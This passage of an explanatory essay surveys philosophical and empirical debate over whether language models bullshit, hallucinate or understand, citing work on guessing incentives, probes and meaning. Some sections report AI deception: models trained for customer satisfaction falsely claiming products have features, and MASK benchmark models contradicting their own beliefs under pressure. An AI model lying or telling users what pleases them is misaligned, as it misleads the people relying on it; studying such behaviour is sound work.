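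This account combines a lack of concern for truth with deception about what the speaker is doing, but the first can occur without the second. In an example Frankfurt discusses, Fania Pascal was unwell and told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which involves only the lack of concern, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

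### The case against ChatGPT

The three philosophers argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. Accuracy is at best a side effect, since true sentences are often likely ones. On this view, ChatGPT could be accurate most of the time and still produce bullshit, because human bullshitters are often right too, and some truth makes bullshit more convincing. A rock is also indifferent to truth, but it isn't a bullshitter because it doesn't produce sentences that look like claims.

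They are less sure about hard bullshit. Developers refine chatbots until they sound like people, which the three compare to artificial selection. If this process gives ChatGPT something like an intention, it is the intention to pass for an ordinary conversation partner with beliefs to express, which would deceive people about what it is doing. The three accept that this argument depends on controversial views about minds.

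They also want people to stop calling a chatbot's false statements hallucinations. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which the three wrote for general readers in July 2024, gives the example of Macbeth, whose perception has gone wrong when he sees a dagger floating toward him. A language model doesn't perceive anything. A hallucination also departs from the way perception normally works, whereas a model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. They think the word misleads policymakers, and also engineers, who may try to fix the problem by giving the model better sources. They expected this to help little, because a model would only use the sources to make its text more convincing.

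The last prediction has held up poorly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which search tools reduced false statements, but adds that a model may still guess when the search finds nothing.

### Replies from other philosophers

Fisher agrees that language models can bullshit but thinks the argument skips a step. Being indifferent to the truth of what you say requires saying something, and on the usual philosophical account, that takes an intention. The wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. If a model has no intentions, it isn't a speaker, so it can't be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Fisher therefore proposes "mindless bullshitting", which a system does when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. This definition depends on whether anything in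 the system checks the answer, rather than on the system's attitudes.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a pond hidden by foliage, and a soaked but good-natured Major. A month later, given the same prompt, it said there was no record of the incident. Fisher wondered whether ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but noted that other users were still getting false accounts. The difference may have come only from the random sampling of tokens.

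The definition is more useful than the example. By Fisher's standard, a chatbot isn't bullshitting when it gets the distance between two cities from Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data, or when it relies on a bad source. So much of what chatbots with search tools do in 2026 falls outside the definition. It is less clear whether a model that answers from its parameters alone is bullshitting, because that depends on whether anything inside the model amounts to an assessment.

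David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) propose instead that we judge the output and leave the process aside. Wyatt's talk on the debate, *Output first*, gives their three reasons. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so total indifference to it can't explain their bad answers. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter humanizes the model, because the human could have cared about the truth. Third, the original argument implies that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that don't exist, which ChatGPT produced on request, with a referee's report from Claude that found real flaws in a draft. It is natural to call the list bullshit, but strange to say the same of the report.

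Hicks, Humphries and Slater had already answered part of this by pointing out that bullshitters are sometimes right, and they could say the same of the report. That answer is weak if the model reliably finds real flaws, because the report then depends on what is in the draft. Wyatt thinks the three reasons are strong but not decisive, because a better account of the process might answer the first and third.

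Wyatt's own definition shows the drawback of looking only at output. For Wyatt, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims. The definition builds on work by Florian Cova, who imagines a tourist ordering the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and receiving sardines in oil. The name is accurate in its way, and whoever wrote the menu had the dish in mind, but it only sounded informative. The definition fits the sardines and the invented articles well. But a careful expert's honest mistake can also fail to advance an inquiry, and Frankfurt wanted a word that would exclude such mistakes.

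Other critics would drop the word "bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, comes closest to defending the original argument, arguing that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan, and Tigard (2025, *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*) either miss it or answer only part of it. But he also rejects the argument because he thinks it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

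The argument implausibly implies that a pocket calculator's answer to 7 × 8 is bullshit, because the calculator has no intention to tell the truth and its results look like claims. One could reply that engineers designed the calculator to be right and the chatbot to be convincing. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what developers train chatbots to do, which is a factual question whose answer has changed since 2022.

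### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Pretraining rewards likely text. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, a model lowers its loss by giving the myth a high probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true.

They compare producing statements with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in this task come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least

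2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

Suppose the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. It can't tell the true date from the others, so its error rate at sorting valid dates from wrong ones is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, and δ is zero because the model is perfectly calibrated. The formula gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, so if the model names a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

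The paper also estimates a base model's overall error rate on facts like these, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that things that turn up only once in a sample indicate how much the sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, can expect to find more new ones.

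*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved an earlier version of this result. The result fits the bullshitter image badly, although the paper's title sounds like support for it. A calibrated model's probabilities contain information about what is true, since claims it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. The model in the birthday example has exactly the right level of uncertainty. It produces a false date because it has to write something, and the training text seldom has "I don't know" after "was born on".

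Kalai and colleagues say this holds only for base models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a chatbot in that direction, so they have to explain why chatbots still make false statements after it.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Their explanation is that developers want models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. The usual test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and nothing by declining. A guess therefore pays no matter how small p is. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average becomes

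p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 3/4, so an answer pays only if the model is more than 75% confident. The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence. Declining always scores 0.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
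| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (They print the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) They looked at ten popular tests, including one of graduate-level science questions and one of software repairs. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

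In one example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. A test that takes no points off for wrong answers would encourage such guesses, since even a 1 in 365 chance of a point is better than none.

Guessing to earn points is better described as "bluffing", a word that Kalai and colleagues also use, than as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. To score well, a model has to pick the answer most likely to be true, as a student does after ruling out two of four options. The answer conceals only the model's uncertainty.

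### A measure of indifference

Preference training, in which people or a program standing in for them compare answers, is a more likely source of real indifference to truth. People often can't check an answer when they rate it, so an answer that merely pleases them can be rated as highly as a true one.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to measure the effect. For each statement, they take the model's internal belief, a number from 0 to 1, and compare it with what the model claims when it talks to a user. They get the belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of the first token of the answer. Their "bullshit index" is

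1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = (mean belief when claiming "true" − mean belief when claiming "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the sign of r does not affect the index. An invented example with four statements shows why this suits Frankfurt's distinction.

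| Internal belief that the statement is true | Sincere speaker claims | Liar claims | Bullshitter claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | true | false | true |
| 0.8 | true | false | false |
| 0.2 | false | true | false |
| 0.1 | false | true | true |
| Correlation r | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Bullshit index | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the sincere speaker, the mean beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15, σ is 0.354 and q is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.99. The liar says the opposite every time and gets the same low index, because the liar's claims also depend on beliefs, while the bullshitter's do not.

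Liang and colleagues used the index on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in a simulated shop. The assistant can see some or all of a product's features, while the customer sees only the price and asks whether the product has a particular feature. They compared each model with a version trained to maximize the customer's immediate satisfaction. After this training, the index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. When the assistant had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, this rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

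The trained models apparently still had much of the information, since their beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, changed less than their claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This is closer to Frankfurt's description than anything in pretraining. It is also a problem for the claim that indifference is built into language models, because the same models' claims followed their beliefs more closely before this training.

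The experiment shows that preference training can make a model indifferent to truth, but it doesn't measure how much this happens in commercial chatbots. The models were small, and the researchers rewarded satisfaction during the conversation, before the customer could find out what the product was like. On their broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training raised the frequency of four kinds of bullshit by only about 8–10%. One was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out the risks. A language model did most of the labeling, and when people labeled the same answers, they often disagreed with one another. The index also treats a first-token probability as a belief, which is a large assumption.

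### Looking for truth inside the model

In their Scientific American article, Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs with "any kind of internal representation at all". Experimenters can test this claim with probes, the small classifiers that researchers used to find the board in Othello-GPT. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had already trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The statements concerned plain facts about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and the probes were right 71–83% of the time on average, depending on the model.

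Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticized this work in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained similar probes on simple statements and found that the probes often failed on test statements containing "not". A probe for truth should also work on statements like "Paris is not the capital of Japan". The probes may have detected something that only correlates with truth in the training examples, such as whether people often write sentences of that kind. A probe's high score therefore doesn't establish that a model represents truth, let alone that it uses the representation when it writes.

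A later study, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), explains at least part of the failure. It found that models represent the truth of simple statements along two directions in their internal activity. One direction tracks truth in all statements, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without "not" mixes the two directions and goes wrong on negated statements, but a probe that separates them works on both kinds. This considerably strengthens the evidence that models have some representation of truth, though mainly for short statements of fact.

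Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism is sometimes taken as support for the bullshitter image, but they also reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people will write. Similarly, natural selection favored survival rather than accurate beliefs, but an animal with an accurate idea of where the water is will survive longer. Experiments have to settle whether a particular model has learned to track truth.

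Some of the best evidence that models use such information comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that lead the model to say it can't answer, and these are active by default when someone asks it a question. When the question names a person the model knows about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress them, and the model answers. They stay active when the question names Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

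The same mechanism may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model lacked information about his papers. If so, the false answer came from an error in a mechanism that tracks whether the model has the information to answer. A system indifferent to whether it had that information would have no use for such a mechanism. The mechanism is also a crude version of the check Fisher asks for, although it tests whether the model recognizes a name, not whether the answer is true.

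Calibration, which can be measured from a model's outputs, supports this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterward, the match was clearly worse. For GPT-4 at least, post-training weakened a connection with truth that pretraining had produced, the opposite of what we would expect if indifference to truth came from predicting the next word.

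### Lying and being wrong

A test of general knowledge can't show whether a model is honest, because a model may be wrong about something it states sincerely. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure accuracy and honesty separately. They give a model a prompt that pressures it to misstate a fact. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count the model's answer as a belief only if it is consistent. The model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

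A proposition might concern the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that always gives 9% is inaccurate but honest, while one that gives 11.4% in response to a neutral question and 4% in a press release is accurate but dishonest. The benchmark has 1,500 examples of six types, listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). For instance, some prompt the model to make up statistics, and others prompt it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to defend a false statement it has already made.

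The lying rates that Ren and colleagues list range from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many avoided giving a clear answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but somewhat less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

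This is bad news about chatbots, but it doesn't fit the bullshitter image very well. In Frankfurt's terms, a model that consistently gives the right figure and then contradicts it under pressure looks more like a liar, much like a press officer who writes what the boss wants. One could object that the "belief" is only an answer to a neutral prompt, and that the model produces whatever suits each prompt. To meet this objection, the neutral answers also have to be mostly right, and the most capable models were over 70% accurate. Ren and colleagues also report that models often acknowledged their lies when asked about them afterward.

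### How often models guess

If indifference to truth comes from predicting the next word, all language models should have it to a similar degree. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes a figure that bears on this. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. What the firm calls the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

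In fall 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and left the rest unanswered, not that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives 295 wrong answers and leaves 205 questions unanswered. With a rate of 4%, the second gives 20 wrong answers and leaves 480 unanswered. Both would score 500 points on an ordinary test. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first would score −385 and the second 440.

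The rate isn't a direct measure of indifference either. A wrong answer may be a wild guess or one the model had good reason to be confident in. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the figure means little without the number of correct answers. A lucky guess counts as correct, so the calculation leaves it out.

Even so, something all four models share can't easily explain why their rates range from 4% to 59%. All four were pretrained to predict text, so the difference probably comes from later training and from how each company weighs a missing answer against a wrong one. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show which choices mattered. Understanding the incentive evidently isn't enough to remove it, since Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI, whose model had the highest of the four rates 14 months after their paper.

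Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a model which writes "I don't know" still has no concern for truth, and that Google has only trained it to produce a different kind of convincing text. But to decline questions without losing many correct answers, a model has to write "I don't know" mostly to questions it would get wrong. This requires something inside the model that distinguishes those questions from the others and affects what it writes.

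## Whether "just" follows: from how a model was made to what it can do

Someone can accept that language models plan rhymes, track an Othello board and recognize some gaps in their knowledge, and still say that a chatbot is just predicting the next word. "Just" turns a description into a verdict about what the system lacks. The argument behind it, which people seldom write out, runs roughly as follows:

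1. Developers trained the model to predict the next word, or one can describe everything it does that way.
2. Predicting the next word requires no understanding.
3. So the model has no understanding.

The other images give the same argument with "recombining word sequences", "compressing the web" or "producing convincing talk" in place of prediction.

The first premise is largely true of a base model, though less so after post-training. The problem is the second premise, which can mean two things. It may mean that a system can predict words without understanding them. That is true, since an n-gram model does it with a table of counts, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A pocket calculator adds numbers without understanding them, yet an accountant who adds numbers may understand them well. The premise may instead mean that nothing that predicts words understands them. Then the conclusion follows,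 but the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. It is also false of people, since readers who supply "barn" at the end of the sentence about the horse and the cow are predicting a word in a sentence they understand.

### Hammers and strings

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this type of mistake the Redescription Fallacy. People commit it when they conclude that a system lacks some capacity because they can describe its operations in simpler terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think, because it is a collection of firing neurons.

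Such an argument needs evidence that the type of system described cannot do the thing in question. Someone who calls a simple phone keyboard "just a table of three-word sequences" has that evidence, because such a table cannot use a word ten places back. Nobody has a comparable proof that large neural networks cannot understand.

Despite the fallacy, critics of language models are right that it matters how a system produces its output, not only what it says. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose makers had stored a good answer to anything a judge might ask. It would talk like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks up answers. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming by default that a language model is a Blockhead and seeing whether evidence can refute this. The training objective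 and the size of the network are often not enough to test the assumption, because they don't show what the model learned. The Othello and rhyming experiments are evidence against it, but Llama's recitation of a Harry Potter book comes close to the lookup Block imagined.

A language model multiplies arrays of numbers, so it could also be called just a number cruncher. Grzankowski and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that compares chatbots to Play-Doh, argue that "token predictor" is a better description because training adjusts those numbers in order to predict tokens. But further training to answer questions is an equally good reason to move to a still higher-level description.

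They add an example of what a low-level description leaves out. Suppose one model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, while another is good at baking questions but can't answer baseball ones. Next-token prediction can't explain this difference, because both models do it. A critic could reply that the training data explains it, which is partly true. But the data made a difference only because each model learned something from it, and the critic still has to explain what each one learned.

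### Two ways to explain a mind away

A debunking argument explains a model's behavior in a way meant to remove the reason for crediting it with understanding or other mental states. A year later, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examined two strategies for constructing one. (Two of the four authors work at Google.)

The robustness strategy is to show that an ability breaks down when the task changes. If a student does well on arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on another teacher's test, a tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorized the answers. Critics reason the same way when a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong because of an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that five of the kiwis are small.

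Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good evidence, but point out that failures have other possible causes. Models were long known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The software may give them the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they don't see the separate letters, which is more like a problem of eyesight than of reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving that answer even to a version in which the mother had died.

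The comparison with people is fair but limited. We forgive the slip about Moses because we have plenty of other evidence that people can think about Bible stories. For a model, the amount of such evidence varies a lot from one ability to another. The robustness strategy therefore works best against a claim about a particular ability of a particular model, and much less well against understanding in general. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that critics who generalize from a few failures treat cognition as all or nothing, although people also vary in abilities such as reading other minds.

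The etiological strategy (from the Greek word for "cause") is to give the behavior a different cause. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish four versions.

| | Based on training | Based on how the model works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mental explanation is unnecessary | The training text contains many descriptions of experiences, which is why models produce them | Apparent assertions are successful token predictions, so there is no need to mention beliefs |
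| A mental explanation is ruled out | The model never shared thoughts with a listener, so it can't have learned to understand | The output comes from matrix multiplication without a body, and pain requires a body |

To show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, a critic needs a better explanation that competes with it, and many alternatives don't. A neuroscientist could in principle explain a remark by the firing of neurons, but few people would conclude that the speaker had no beliefs. Training to predict the next token doesn't compete with reasoning either, because predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem.

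"It predicts the next token" is a simple explanation, but it would fit any output, so it doesn't tell us what to expect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes this point about its own results. Models' confidence and the length of their explanations changed systematically with an experimental variable, in ways that differed between models. Nobody could have worked that out from the fact that the models predict tokens.

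Grzankowski and colleagues see it as a strength of mental explanations that they make predictions. If a model can keep track of what other people believe, it should pass new tests of that ability. But such a hypothesis can also turn out to be wrong. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 recognized that the person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. The description "next-token prediction" was compatible with either result, but the failure counted against a general ability to track beliefs in GPT-3.5 and in favor of a more specific rival hypothesis, that the model was matching familiar stories.

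To rule out a mental explanation, a critic has to show that understanding requires a certain history or structure and that the model lacks it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asserts that a language model generates text without representing the reader's state of mind. But representing what people want and believe would help a system predict dialogue and please the people who rate its answers, so training could have produced such representations. Experiments are needed to find out whether it did. Cognitive scientists also still disagree about whether pain or any other experience requires a body.

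Grzankowski and colleagues arrive at a position called modest inflationism. They are willing to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots when there is an undemanding account of those states, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. They take one such account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and has the right effects on thought and action. A system could have beliefs in this sense without feeling anything. One might object that anybody can make a claim true by weakening the definition. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this definition picks out a real type of mental state, which people also have, though human beliefs may involve much more.

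That reply is reasonable, but their starting point is weaker. They treat people's readiness to talk about chatbots' beliefs as evidence, though other findings can overturn it. But they acknowledge that people can also be taken in by ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot, so most of the support has to come from experiments on what is inside the model.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) compares such experiments with several philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state represents a thing if the state carries information about that thing, affects what the system does, supports sensible reasoning, mirrors the thing's structure, or arose because it was useful for tracking the thing. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all these conditions, and Othello-GPT is one of their main examples.

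They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. A small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which is hard to reconcile with the pursuit of a single goal. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior. In 2024 their best evidence came from models playing simple economic games. The long software projects that models now complete are better evidence, because the system has to keep to an aim over many steps. It is still unclear whether the system has that aim apart from the user's instructions.

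### What shaped the model

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander starts from the first premise, that next-token prediction shaped the model, and argues that this doesn't tell us what the model's thinking is like. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can even take a vow of celibacy.

Alexander admits that this comparison is "slightly off", because reproduction and next-token prediction belong to different levels. His full scheme has four.

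| Level | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer process | Evolution favors survival and reproduction | Companies design models to make a profit |
| Learning process | The brain predicts what its senses will report next | Training rewards prediction of the next token |
| What the system learns | A picture of the world, and methods such as carrying the 1 | A picture of the world, and methods for using it |
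| How it carries this out | Cells that track location using a doughnut-shaped pattern of activity | A character count that lies on a curve in six dimensions |

The second row depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. Alexander says that neuroscientists increasingly see this as a key principle of the brain, but his only support is a Wikipedia passage that presents predictive coding as a theory. His claim that people are also predictors is therefore much less secure than the corresponding claim about models.

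Even if the theory is right, people differ from language models. People can act to change what they will sense next, for example by turning their heads, whereas a model in pretraining receives a fixed text. People also don't speak by predicting what someone would say. A base model, however, writes by sampling from its predictions, so prediction is much more visible in what it does than reproduction is in a mathematician's work.

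Alexander's main argument requires only a clear case in which a simple objective produced something complicated. Evolution is such a case however the brain learns, so the argument doesn't depend on predictive coding. Keller and Eisenmann use this simpler version. They point out that the pressure to survive and reproduce led animals to defend territory and form social bonds, and they see no reason why a simple training objective should imply simple processing. The study of how Claude places line breaks directly supports their view, because Claude used intricate geometry to predict the next token.

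But evolution also shaped oysters to survive and reproduce, so we can't conclude that a process has produced a mind in a given case just because it can produce one. Alexander goes further when he says that the learned methods of both humans and AIs "look like good, normal thinking". Some may, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path way of adding isn't much like the method taught in school. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what its methods are like, and so far they can do this for only a small part of what it does.

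### Whether the words mean anything

A critic can argue about meaning instead of inferring what a model can do from how it was trained. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) does this with two premises: that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

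Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise is Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though the other meaning would have made her statement true. They extend this to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions instead of another. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

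For the second premise, they rely partly on how models process text. The software turns "bat" into the same vector (a list of numbers) whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so they conclude that nothing in the model distinguishes the two meanings. But the vector is the same only at the first step. Keller and Eisenmann use the same word to explain how attention then changes the vector, which may start with features of both animals and sports and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. So a model can have different internal states for the two meanings, and those states can affect what it writes next.

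Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which doesn't depend on this detail. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and that the statistical patterns in their text had been the same. Training would then have produced the same model. If so, the model responds to patterns that usually go along with meaning, not to meaning itself.

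It is hard to imagine the patterns staying the same, though. If "bat" meant a suitcase, people would write that bats have handles and that airlines lose them. To keep all the patterns, English* would have to replace the meanings of thousands of words in a coordinated way. One can perhaps construct such a language, but people can tell it from English by looking at what others are pointing at. The argument therefore seems to depend on whether a system can learn from text alone what words refer to.

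Some philosophers think a speaker can use a word meaningfully without knowing much about its meaning. In an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, since Gödel proved incompleteness. But when Lucy repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can get its words in the same way, since the words in its training text have a history of meaningful use.

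Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy has to intend to use the name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. The example is convincing, but what it implies for models is less clear, because this intention can be unconscious and very slight, and the two sides disagree about whether a model's internal states could amount to one.

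Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the output seems meaningful if it isn't. An ant crawling across sand might by chance leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". Anyone who saw it would read it as a sentence, even knowing that an ant had made it. They call this "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. The stochastic parrots paper gives a similar account.

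Developers train language models to write like people, which is a serious reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot. Coherent letters from an unknown pen pal are good evidence of a mind because, until recently, hardly anything else could have written them. The same letters from a language model are weaker evidence. But this doesn't weaken the experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal activity and its output changed as they had predicted, because those results don't depend on the impression the text makes on a reader.

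Meaningless output would not show that a model has no mind, either. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. One can doubt whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has beliefs.

### Learning from text alone

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether models understand language. It illustrates the worry about learning from text alone with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's image of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so at some point the learner needs contact with something outside the language.

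Text does contain more about the world than the dictionary suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models examples that paired color names with numerical codes. From examples that included shades of red, models could work out codes for blues, such as navy, that weren't in the examples. To check that the models hadn't just memorized the codes, the researchers also rotated the whole system, which gave every color a new code but preserved the relations between colors. So a model can learn how colors are related without seeing any. But the relations alone don't settle what the words refer to, because different sets of things can be related in the same way.

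Language models' mistakes on Ullman's altered stories may show a practical limit of learning from text. Other researchers found that many of these mistakes came from failing to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag. When the prompt stated this, many of the mistakes disappeared. People seldom write down something so obvious, so a system trained only on text has fewer chances to learn it. Some knowledge is therefore harder, but not impossible, to learn from text, and training on images should help. This is why Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection from text "fragile".

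### Capability, understanding and consciousness

Someone who calls a language model "just" autocomplete may mean that it can't do some task, that it doesn't understand what it is doing, or that it has no experiences. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Capability is the easiest to test, because one can give the model new tasks and check the results. Computers checked many of the mathematical proofs of 2026. The test does not depend on a theory of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider such output meaningless but still hold that people can gain knowledge from it, and a program that works is useful whether or not its author had intentions.

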